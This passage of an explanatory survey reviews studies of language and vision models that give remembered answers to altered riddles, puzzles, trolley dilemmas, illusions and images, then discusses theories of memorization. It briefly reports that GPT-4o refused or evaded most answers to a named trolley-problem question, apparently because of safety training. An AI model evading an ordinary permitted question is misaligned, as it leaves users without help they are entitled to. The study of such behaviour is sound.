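The variants are also uneven in quality. One is based on a puzzle in which three ants on the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the chance that at least two collide is 3/4. In the variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the official answer is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4, and one of them explained that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". This seems a reasonable correction, because the variant's wording contradicts itself.

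Another variant changes the old riddle about a dog that crosses a river without getting wet because the river is frozen. The new version takes place on a hot, rainy day, and the official answer is that the dog is bald. This is a new riddle, and a poor one, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model was recalling the original.

Other failures are much harder to excuse. In one altered puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room full of fire, a room full of trained shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the familiar version, the lions haven't eaten for three years, so they are dead. One model's answer to the altered puzzle was still the lions, on the grounds that they would be "dead or extremely weak" after three days.

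The researchers also tried to classify what goes wrong inside the solutions. They split each step into a premise and a conclusion and sorted the steps into five types:

- a correct conclusion that follows from a correct premise
- a wrong conclusion from a correct premise
- a wrong conclusion from a wrong premise
- a correct conclusion reached by luck from a wrong premise
- a plain restatement of a clue

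In the open models' solutions, 46–51% of steps were sound and roughly 25–35% ended in a wrong conclusion. The most common fault in a premise was that it gave too little evidence for the model's conclusion. GPT-4o labeled the steps, and its agreement with human labelers was 71%, well below the roughly 91% agreement among the humans. More importantly for this report, the categories don't show whether a step came from the original puzzle, so a model that recites the old solution can get the same labels as one that reasons badly.

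The structured prompt instructed the model to read the problem twice, list what it was given, solve it step by step and check the answer against the question. It also instructed the model not to use memorized solutions or "standard" interpretations that the problem did not state. The open models gained between 4.7 and 10.1 points, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues put the gain for proprietary models at about 10%. Even with these instructions, four of the five open models failed on more than 60% of the variants.

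### Problems without a solution

RoR-Bench, a Chinese collection by Yan and colleagues, contains 158 pairs of text problems, mostly at elementary-school level, which 17 people gathered from the internet and altered. Another 57 pairs use pictures.

For 32 of the text problems, the annotators made the altered version impossible to solve. For example, they asked how to find a ball of a different weight with an inaccurate balance. Even the best model, o1, gave the right reply only 14% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 3% of the time. When the researchers guaranteed that the wording was correct and included another unsolvable problem with its answer, GPT-4.5's score rose from 13% to 58%, but R1's reached only 11%. Recalling a particular puzzle may not be the only cause of these failures. Nearly every problem in a schoolbook has an answer, so a model could learn to treat problems as solvable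 without memorizing any of them.

Yan and colleagues also tried putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt beside the altered one. This raised the average score of nine leading models by only about 5 points, even though it should have made the difference easy to spot. Showing the models five other altered problems with their answers raised the average by about 10 points.

Many of the picture problems use famous optical illusions. In one, a stack of identical shaded diamonds seems to get darker from top to bottom, although it doesn't. The altered question asks about the shading within each diamond, which does get darker, but from bottom to top. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4.5, o1 and GPT-4o) had the highest scores on the originals, at 87–91%, and the lowest on the altered versions, at 15–19%. Yan and colleagues noticed that these models were much more likely than the others to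 name the illusion in their replies. Recognizing the illusion seems to have lowered their scores on the altered questions.

### Results from 2026

The newest of these tests is the one by Fascendini and colleagues, published in June 2026, in which the models answered without extended reasoning. One riddle asks how many bananas you can eat on an empty stomach. The answer is one, because after that your stomach is no longer empty. In the altered version your stomach is completely full, and the answer is zero. The table gives estimated accuracy on the 30 riddles and their altered versions, and the share of riddles that each model could recite almost word for word from the opening:

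| Model | Riddles (%) | Altered riddles (%) | Recited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 91.1 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 61.6 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.1 | 53.4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1 | 43.5 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 30.1 | 43 |

Because the test used only 30 riddles, Opus 4.6's true accuracy on the altered versions could plausibly be anywhere between 20% and 43%, so it may be no worse than GPT-5.4. But the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other models is far too large to be chance. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite the same number of riddles, and both solved nearly all the originals, yet Opus 4.6 missed about 70% of the altered versions and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed about 9%. So memorizing a riddle does not by itself cause the error.

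Fascendini and colleagues also recorded whether each reply took the question literally or looked for a trick. Of the wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% relied on a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for one in only about 3% of its replies to altered riddles, compared with 78% for Opus 4.6. This measure is broader than exemplar substitution, because a model could look for a trick in anything that sounds like a riddle, even one it has never seen. People made the opposite mistake, solving only about half of the real riddles, usually because they took them too literally.

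None of these tests covers the models released in the autumn of 2026. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) is a collection of 23,777 puzzles from the website Puzzling Stack Exchange. GPT-6.1, a more recent model than those in the tests above, solved 74.8% of a set of 255 that includes ciphers, wordplay and logic problems. To check for memorization, the collection has 254 puzzles posted after GPT-6.1's training data ends. But these are ordinary puzzles, so we can't tell from a high score whether the model would notice a change to a famous one.

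### Trolleys and stolen medicine

Famous moral dilemmas are a special case because they have no agreed answer. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can pull a lever to send it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, you can stop it only by pushing someone off a bridge into its path. In the Heinz dilemma, which the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg used to study moral development, a man steals a drug he cannot afford to save his dying wife. Much has been written about all three, and a model that has learned from this writing can repeat the usual verdict and reasons.

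In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) gave the standard trolley and Heinz dilemmas to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Seven would pull the lever and one declined to choose. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro would push the person off the bridge. All eight thought Heinz was right to steal the drug. The models readily recognized these dilemmas, and the researchers warn that such familiar cases may set off "well-rehearsed summaries" instead of a fresh judgment. They suggest changing how likely the drug is to work, whether Heinz has a legal way to get it, or whether the theft would harm other patients. Until someone tests these changes, we can't tell whether the models agreed about Heinz because they weighed his situation or because they remembered how people usually judge it.

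Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, did change the prompts, though only their wording. He began with a prompt from an earlier study, which reads "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and demands a yes or no. In one variant he described the scenario instead of naming it, and in another he kept the name but asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. He put each version to four OpenAI models 100 times. These are the percentages of replies in favor of pulling the lever or pushing the person:

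| Model | Lever: named | Lever: described | Push: named | Push: described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 5 | 43 |

GPT-4o's jump from 14% to 100% yes mostly reflects fewer evasive answers, not a change of mind. When Himmelreich named the problem, 69% of its replies were refusals or gave no clear answer. He blames safety training, which the request for personal advice ("Should I") seems to trigger. That can't be the whole explanation, because the described version apparently asked for advice too and got a clear yes every time. The question about permissibility kept the name and got 99% yes. GPT-4o therefore seems to become evasive only when a prompt combines the famous name with a request for advice. Its answers were also unstable, as the prompt that got 14% yes had gotten 30% nine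 days earlier.

The footbridge results are harder to explain by refusals. With the named version, o3 answered yes in 5% of replies and no in 40%, so about 11% of its clear answers favored pushing. With the described version, at least 61% did. We would expect this if the name leads the model to recall the verdict most people give, while the description makes it work the case out. But a description also adds many words, any of which could have shifted the answer.

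GPT-4o-mini gave perhaps the most suspicious result. It answered "yes" to the lever question in nearly every version, including one where Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". A general bias toward "yes" doesn't explain this, since the model almost always answered "no" when asked whether to push in the footbridge case.

Other tests change the story or the facts. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) rewrites the trolley problem as an equivalent airplane crash, much as Malek and colleagues replaced the chameleons in a puzzle with football fans. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) changes a morally irrelevant detail, such as the weather, or removes one sentence of background. A sound judge should give the same verdict after either kind of change. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) varies who is on the track, using lobsters, sleeping people or sentient robots, so the verdict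 may reasonably change.

An altered dilemma is a clean test of exemplar substitution only if hardly anyone would dispute the answer. Suppose the main track is empty and one person is standing on the side track. Pulling the lever would kill that person and save nobody, so a model that still recommended it would be answering the famous trolley problem instead of the altered one.

### Can the models not reason, or do they not get that far?

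Yan and colleagues conclude that their models recite instead of reasoning when a problem looks classic. Malek and colleagues go further and suggest that language models imitate their training data rather than truly reason. But they also write that the failures don't come from an inability to reason about easy problems, because the models did better when the story changed. This second claim fits their evidence better. If the models could not reason at all, a new story should not help, since they would have no famous solution to recall. A narrower claim is that familiar wording leads a model to recall the old solution before it has done the reasoning it is capable of.

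The river crossing supports this narrower claim, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had every fact it needed and had worked out for itself that the load of 290 was within the limit of 300. It then denied that the boat could carry the load, so it seems right to say that the model wasn't reasoning in any useful sense on that puzzle. But this doesn't show that it never reasons, just as overlooking a three-move mate doesn't show that a chess expert can't play chess.

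Familiar wording can't explain every failure, though, since GPT-4o also failed on nearly half of the new stories. The filter on those stories favored ones that a model could solve, so GPT-4o's true failure rate on such problems may be higher. The weaker models of 2024 probably failed both because they lacked skill and because the changed puzzle resembled the old one.

Fascendini and colleagues respond to another defense of the models, that assuming a trick is a sensible bet because almost every riddle on the internet has one. They reply that, whatever we call this, the models still don't check whether the question needs a trick. That is a fair description of Opus 4.6, but not of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which in their own results had learned the riddles just as well and nearly always answered the altered ones literally.

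## Do vision-language models report what an image shows or what they remember?

A model that gets an altered riddle wrong may lack the reasoning skill to solve it. Counting a dog's legs in a photograph takes hardly any reasoning, so pictures are a good way to test for exemplar substitution. If a model says that a five-legged dog has four legs, it either didn't see the extra leg or didn't use what it saw.

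In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of seven kinds of subject. They used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals and to change the logos on cars and shoes, and they drew the flags, boards and other abstract pictures with code. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", so that the wording would not suggest the familiar answer.

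On 66 unaltered pictures, all five models identified every subject and answered every question correctly. On the test pictures their mean accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the wrong answer that the researchers had written down in advance:

| Subject | Change | Correct (%) | Expected wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | one extra leg | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Car and shoe logos | a changed stripe, circle or other element | 6.13 | 92.99 |
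| Flags | one star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess and Chinese chess pieces | one piece missing or replaced | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Game boards | one row or column more or fewer | 2.26 | 93.45 |
| Optical illusions | half unaltered, half with the answer reversed | 50.87 | 49.05 |
| Patterned grids | one cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44 | 43.45 |

The overall averages understate how often the models gave a memorized answer about familiar things, because they include the illusions and grids. The illusion questions are yes-or-no and half the pictures are unaltered, so the last column for that row is just the error rate. On the altered illusions alone, the models were right 24% of the time. The researchers invented the grids, so no model can have memorized them, and the expected wrong answer is the number that the surrounding cells suggest. Without these two rows, mean accuracy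 is about 9% and the canonical-answer rate is about 87%.

The perfect score on unaltered pictures confirms that the models have learned the canonical answers, which a paired test requires. It doesn't show that they can count legs, because a model that answers "four" for every dog would get all the ordinary dogs right without counting.

Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which scored 30.72%. Most of its advantage came from chess, where it was right 85% of the time, compared with 5% on animals.

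The pictures are clear to people who have time to look at them. Vo and colleagues had 78 volunteers read a question about how many legs an animal had, then showed them each animal for a fixed time. Those who saw each picture for two seconds got 94% of the altered animals right. Those who saw it for a fifth of a second got 50% right and gave the usual number 34% of the time. So people who get only a glimpse also tend to fall back on what they know about animals.

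### What triggers the familiar answer?

Vo and colleagues suspected that the surroundings led the models to the familiar answer by helping them recognize the subject. They cut the objects out of the photographs and redrew the abstract pictures without their usual setting. Mean accuracy rose by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and the share of familiar answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

That is a large effect, but correct answers replaced only about half of the canonical answers that disappeared. Other mistakes replaced the rest, rising from about 7% to 27% of all answers, so the models often still miscounted when there was less to remind them of the familiar case.

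When the researchers reminded the models of the subject by printing its name above the picture, such as "Adidas" over a four-striped logo, mean accuracy fell by 4.49 points. When they put the name in the question, o4-mini's accuracy dropped from 44% to 16% on altered chess positions but stayed at 0.18% on animals, already too low to fall much further.

However, Alzahrani and colleagues found in their control that removing the name had almost no effect. The two results are compatible if models can recognize a parrot from the picture alone but rely more on the name when the picture shows a chess position or an unusual flag.

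Changing the prompt helped little. Telling the models to answer only from what is visible added 1.87 points, and asking them to check their answers added 2.70. On the animal images, telling them to locate each leg before counting added less than one point.

More specific prompts helped some open models with flags. In *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) reproduced the errors with Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL. When they asked for the coordinates of every star along with the count, accuracy on altered flags rose to as much as 40%. But counting animal legs remained difficult, and the smaller Qwen model often undercounted when the prompt was detailed.

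### CounterCount

Some of these tasks are hard even without a misleading memory. A model could easily lose track of the 19 lines in each direction on a Go board. Alzahrani and colleagues kept most of the numbers small in CounterCount. They generated 554 pairs of pictures and checked every pair by hand. Each pair has a familiar version and one in which a part occurs an unusual number of times. The 379 subjects include a giraffe with five heads, a car with six wheels and a gecko with one leg.

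They tested 16 models, all but two of which, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, have downloadable weights. They switched off reasoning for every model in the main runs, so the scores reflect quick answers, not the best the models can do.

Given four options, the models averaged 91.6% on the familiar pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human scores are somewhat inflated because each uses the majority vote of 25 people per picture, and everyone had first passed a trial that included altered pictures. But that can hardly explain the 48-point gap between people and models on the altered pictures.

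When shown altered pictures, the models gave the canonical count in 39.1% of their answers and another wrong answer in 11.4%. The canonical count therefore made up 77% of the errors, compared with about 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. The multiple-choice format does not explain this pattern, because the results were similar when the models completed a sentence in their own words. They got 46.8% right and gave the canonical count 39.3% of the time.

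Good results on familiar pictures did not predict good results on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the familiar pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller open model from Google, got 64.6% of the altered ones right.

Results varied widely by subject. On spiders, insects and similar creatures, the models were right about 20% of the time and gave the canonical count 73% of the time. On buildings, they were right 82% of the time and gave the canonical count 9% of the time. One likely reason is that every spider has eight legs, whereas a cottage can have any number of chimneys, so a model has less to memorize about cottages. Legs are also harder to count because they are thin and numerous.

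Missing parts misled the models far more than added ones. When the researchers removed parts, 64–67% of the answers were canonical, compared with 22–36% when they added parts. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook and that the model fills the gap from memory. Filling the gap would often be sensible in an ordinary photograph, since a cat with three visible legs usually has a fourth out of view, but the researchers had checked that the edited area was fully visible in these images.

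The figure for additions is surprisingly low compared with the 94% that Vo and colleagues found for animals with an extra leg. The models in CounterCount are newer, but the edits also differ. Four extra heads on a giraffe are much easier to notice than a fifth leg. The rate for "added parts" therefore depends heavily on how conspicuous the parts are.

Findings on model size also conflict. Vo and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the canonical answer 53% of the time, while the 72-billion-parameter version gave it 68% of the time. In CounterCount, larger models did better on altered pictures than smaller models from the same family, except in the Gemma-3 family.

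### Attempts to shift the answer

Alzahrani and colleagues then changed the question, the picture or the model's processing to see which changes would reduce the error. These are the average effects on multiple-choice answers to altered pictures:

| Change | Models | Accuracy (points) | Canonical answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic name in the question | 16 | almost none | almost none |
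| Everything blurred except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warning that pictures may be altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Thinking mode switched on | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| More attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

The blurring experiment left the legs or wheels sharp and blurred the rest of the subject, making it harder to recognize. Accuracy rose, which suggests that recognizing the subject contributes to the error. But the model can still identify an animal from a sharp feather or hoof, so blurring can't show how much of the error would remain if the model couldn't recognize the subject at all.

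The warning told models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Their mean accuracy still reached only 53.8%. This small gain, like the one from the notice that Yan and colleagues added to their altered puzzles, suggests that the models were not mainly correcting what they took to be a mistake.

Alzahrani and colleagues tested thinking mode on only four open models, two from the Qwen3.5 family and two from Gemma-4. Each could write up to 16,384 tokens. The 3.8-point gain comes from a single run, and it doesn't show how GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5 would do with reasoning on.

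In the main test by Vo and colleagues, reasoning models did little better overall than the others. The exception was chess, where all three reasoning models got more than 26% of the altered positions right, while the two ordinary models each got less than 10%. Perhaps it is easier to go through a chessboard square by square in writing than to go through an animal's legs one by one.

They also sorted the answers of o3, o4-mini and Grok-4 by how many thinking tokens the model used. As thinking length increased, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell, while canonical answers kept becoming rarer. These results don't establish that the extra thinking caused the fall, because the models determined how long to think and may have thought longest about the pictures that were hardest for them. o3 used no thinking tokens on 36% of the questions.

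Access to tools, such as a program for cropping and enlarging the picture, raised o4-mini's accuracy only from 23% to 25%. The model used a tool on about 30% of the questions and got 52% of those right, although these may have been questions on which tools were especially useful.

### Failure to see and failure to use

A model can wrongly answer "four" for several reasons. The image encoder may lose the fifth leg before the language model receives the input. The language model may receive the information but answer from its prior, or it may count the legs incorrectly. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these errors.

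Vo and colleagues tested whether the image encoder of LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, captures an animal's extra leg. They averaged the encoder's output into 1,152 numbers per picture and trained a *linear probe* on them, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers to decide between two options, here four legs and five. They adjusted the weights on 5,598 pictures of mammals and tested the probe on 696 others.

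The probe was right 95.26% of the time. The full model, using the same encoder, was right 49.71% of the time, no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. A probe on the last layer of the language model was still right 89% of the time, so information that distinguished the two groups reached that layer but had almost no effect on the answer.

There are two reasons for caution. The five-legged animals had gone through an extra round of editing, and a probe trained on thousands of them could pick up traces of that editing as well as the extra leg. The model also counted poorly when memory played no part. Shown four or five plain rectangles, it was right only 66% of the time, while the probe was right 99% of the time. Its failure on animals therefore seems to come from both weak counting and a strong prior.

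An experiment with a hint also suggests that models count poorly. Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini a labeled four-legged animal and a labeled five-legged one, then told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of canonical answers fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only to 8%. The model gave a different wrong number in roughly four out of five cases. GPT-4.1 reached 61% accuracy under the same conditions, though the five-legged example and the hint made "five" an easy guess.

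The pictures contained enough information for a model to count correctly. Moondream-2B, a small model that marks the position of each object it finds, got 74% of the altered animals right when the researchers counted its marks. Molmo-72B, a larger model trained to point at objects, got 90% right on the questions where it pointed. These models have to find each leg before it can be counted, so a remembered number is less likely to affect the answer.

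Attention weights offer another way to study the problem. They determine how much each token in a model draws on other tokens, including those that represent parts of the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much weight the token that produces the answer gave to the counted parts. Averaged over the layers, this weight was 35% higher for correct answers than for wrong ones in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 20% higher in Gemma-3-4B.

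To test whether the difference matters, they raised the weights for the counted parts in selected heads. If those parts together hold a share A of a head's attention, multiplying their weights by α changes the share to

αA ÷ (αA + 1 − A)

With α = 3, for example, a share of 10% becomes 25%. In some settings, the researchers also blocked attention to the rest of the picture. The method added no new information, so the average gain of 3.3 points suggests that the models already had some evidence they were not using. But the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and kept the best, and they had to mark the right parts of the picture themselves, so the gain is closer to an upper limit for this method than to what a user could expect.

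A model can attend strongly to the right part of an image and still answer incorrectly. Vo and colleagues show an altered Audi logo on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave strong attention to all five circles but answered "four". A few examples like this don't contradict the averages.

Vo and colleagues also put the original and the altered animal side by side and asked whether both had the same number of legs. The five models correctly answered "no" only 12% of the time. This result fits either explanation, since the models may have missed the extra leg or assumed the usual number for both animals without comparing them.

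### Illusions that aren't there

Optical illusions are famous examples with well-known explanations. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A model that has read about this illusion can say the lines are the same length without comparing them.

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested this with ten well-known illusions. For each, he made a look-alike that is just what it appears to be, which he calls an illusion-illusion. In one, the arrows have plainly different lengths. In another, the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit is replaced by an ordinary duck. He also made simpler control pictures for most of the illusions and showed all the images to eight models.

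GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognized most of the real illusions but also mistook most of the look-alikes for illusions. The other five models did poorly throughout, so their errors are weak evidence about memory. When Ullman began the question with "In the following visual illusion", the three leading models treated all or nearly all of the look-alikes as illusions. That result is harder to interpret because the models may have been agreeing with the user.

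The test was small, with one look-alike per illusion, and the leading models also reported illusions in some of the simple controls. Vo and colleagues' larger set gave similar results for most models. GPT-4.1, for example, was right on 92% of the original illusions and 5% of the altered ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, scoring 43% on the originals and 66% on the altered ones.

More recent models do better in some respects. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 newly drawn pictures based on 25 illusions. When asked about the physical facts, such as which line is actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. Haiku did so 3% of the time with thinking and 13% without.

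When Watanabe asked how the pictures looked, the models again gave the illusory answers, but many of those answers depended on the drawing. He had made versions in which the misleading elements favored the opposite answer, and for many figures the models' answers changed accordingly. A model that was only repeating what people say about a famous figure would not be expected to change its answers this way.

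The result differed for five figures, where the models still reported the illusion after Watanabe removed the elements that cause it. In the Kanizsa triangle, discs with pieces cut out suggest a triangle that isn't drawn. When the cut-out pieces face outward, the triangle disappears, but the models reported one in 90–100% of their replies. Sonnet reported it more often in this version than in the real illusion. In a check before the main run, summaries of the models' thinking before they replied included the illusion's name and its "typical" answer.

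Both models were also good at detecting real differences. When lines or discs differed by 10%, Sonnet chose the larger one at least 99% of the time, even when asked only how they looked. But Watanabe had removed the misleading elements from these pictures too, so they no longer looked much like the famous illusions. These models have not yet been tested on Ullman's harder case, in which the arrowheads remain and the lines differ in length.

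### Watches at ten past ten

Image generators can make a similar mistake in reverse, drawing the standard form of an object when the user has asked for another. Advertisements usually show watches at 10:10, and Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, measured how often generators do the same. He asked 52 models for pictures of three clocks without giving a time, and in 67% of the pictures all three showed 10:10. He then asked 20 current models for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Only 34% of the pictures had all three times right, and in 21% every clock still showed 10:10. Describing the position of the hands in words did not help, but attaching a simple drawing of the clock faces raised the share of fully correct pictures to 75%, though two of the 20 models couldn't accept a drawing. In an earlier trial, some models printed the requested time on the dial but left the hands at 10:10. GPT 2.5 Flare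 and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time correctly, while Flux.2 Max and Flux.2 Pro showed 10:10 on every clock unless they had the drawing. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, found that four older generators set both hands correctly in fewer than 1% of pictures. Those generators also made mistakes with fractions of round objects, often drawing a whole pizza or an ordinary slice instead of the requested amount.

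## Why do models memorize single examples, and when do they learn rules instead?

A model that answers "89" when asked for 27 + 62 may have learned to add, or it may have stored this one sum. Both make "89" more probable, so training favors them equally. They differ only on sums that were not in the training data. Researchers call storing a particular case *memorization* and learning something that carries over to new cases *generalization*.

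One model can both memorize examples and learn rules. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but "went" has to be memorized, so a child who says "goed" has applied the rule to an exception. A network with enough weights can learn the rule for regular verbs and store the exceptions. Exemplar substitution is the opposite mistake, because the model recalls an answer that it should have worked out. Training does little to correct this mistake if altered cases rarely appear in the training text, and versions of the surgeon riddle that stress that the surgeon is male are presumably rare there.

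### Feldman's argument for memorizing rare cases

Image classifiers typically got 95–100% of their training examples right, often while getting only 50–80% of new ones right, so they must have memorized many labels. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner has to do this to be as accurate as possible. Machine learning courses, by contrast, usually teach memorization as the opposite of generalization, because a learner that fits every oddity in its data, including the mislabeled examples, should do worse on new data.

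He starts from the fact that a class like "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species photographed in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. A few are common and a great many are rare, which gives the data a long tail. Many subpopulations will therefore appear exactly once in a training set.

If a picture is the only one of its kind in the training data and its label can't be inferred from the other pictures, the learner can get it right only by memorizing the label. Whether this helps on new pictures depends on how often that kind recurs. If the kind makes up about one in n of all pictures, memorizing the label lowers the error rate by roughly 1/n. If the kind will almost never recur, memorizing it gains nothing. The learner has seen each kind only once and can't tell which will recur, so it has to memorize them all to avoid missing the useful ones. It also has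 to memorize a mislabeled picture if the picture is the only one of its kind and, as far as the learner can tell, the label is more likely right than wrong.

Feldman turns this into a bound:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of single examples the learner gets wrong

A single example is one whose subpopulation appears only once in the training data. The factor τ₁ is the average true frequency of such a subpopulation:

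τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] ÷ E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E is the average over the frequencies that subpopulations might have. Apart from a factor of n, α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that a subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once. The numerator has an extra factor of α, so the ratio is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once.

Feldman calculates how much error a learner adds by not memorizing single examples. He uses 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A learner that guesses among ten classes gets nine in ten of these examples wrong, so its error rises by 0.47 × 0.17 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points.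 The best possible learner has an error of about 15% in this setting. The increase nearly disappears if no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, because anything that appears only once is then unlikely to matter later.

Preventing memorization does seem to reduce accuracy in practice. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect a model, which makes it impossible to memorize individual labels. Feldman cites an experiment in which this training lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of pictures of house numbers, and from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits.

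A famous riddle appears many times in the training data, so it is not in the long tail. The full version of Feldman's bound also covers repeated examples. Getting one of these wrong adds more to the expected error than getting a one-time example wrong, because a case that was common in training is probably common afterwards. His argument therefore gives even more reason to memorize the surgeon riddle than a picture that appears once.

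Feldman's account also suggests why a memorized example can mislead. To explain how memorizing one picture helps with later ones, Feldman assumes that every member of a subpopulation has the same label, and that a learner's answer for one member tends to carry over to the rest. This works well for a riddle that has only been reworded. An altered riddle looks like another member of the subpopulation but has a different answer, so carrying over the memorized answer produces an error.

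### What happens when the memorized examples are removed?

Feldman measures how far a learner has memorized the label of an example as

memorization = chance of getting it right if trained with it − chance of getting it right if trained without it

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much training on a picture improves a network's chance of labeling it correctly, using standard collections of pictures. If networks trained on a picture label it correctly 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 10% of the time, its score is 0.85. Leaving out one picture at a time would have taken millions of training runs, so they trained thousands of networks on random selections of 70% of the pictures. For each picture, they then compared the networks trained on it with those that weren't.

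In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 32% of the training pictures had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Training without them lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when the same number were removed at random. The difference is modest, but if memorizing atypical pictures were useless, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones.

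The theory also predicts that memorizing a picture should help a model classify a few similar pictures and have little effect on others. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which one memorized training picture raised the chance of classifying a particular test picture correctly by at least 15 percentage points. Of the 888 test pictures in these pairs, 774 depended this strongly on just one training picture. When they trained models without the memorized pictures in these pairs, overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, but accuracy on the 888 test pictures fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

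Some of this is an artifact of the many near-duplicates in CIFAR-100. The strongest pairs were almost always duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of those showed similar things in unrelated photographs. The method found only 35 pairs in MNIST, which has many examples of each handwritten digit, and where one 3 looks much like another. Memorization was less necessary there because a general pattern covered nearly every example.

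*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) treats the experiments on images and text as support, but notes that some of the theoretical settings may not resemble typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of features. A model that has memorized rare examples may be better able to handle new mixtures of their features, in which case generalization builds on memorization.

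### How much can a language model store?

The findings so far concern labels on pictures. For text, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorization in bits. They trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random choice among 2,048 options carries 11 bits, so writing down one sequence takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If someone with the model needs only 100 more bits to write the sequence down, the model has stored the other 604. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so the model can only have stored those bits by memorizing the sequence.

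As Morris and colleagues trained a model on more sequences, the total it stored rose until it reached a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the model's weights). Doubling the number of bits used for each weight raised the average limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Other measurements give lower figures:

- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which came from invented facts.
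- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits when transformers, the type of network behind most language models, memorized random labels.
- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2.00 bits per parameter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished model.

The experiments stored different kinds of material in different networks, so probably no single constant applies to all of them. On the adapter study's largest dataset, one model's adapter learned the general statistics of random tokens, which reduced the number of bits needed to encode even sequences it had never seen from 1,068 to about 840. But no training sequence fell below 704 bits, so by this measure the adapter had memorized none of them.

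Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorized small datasets and began to generalize once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. They suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and so learns patterns.

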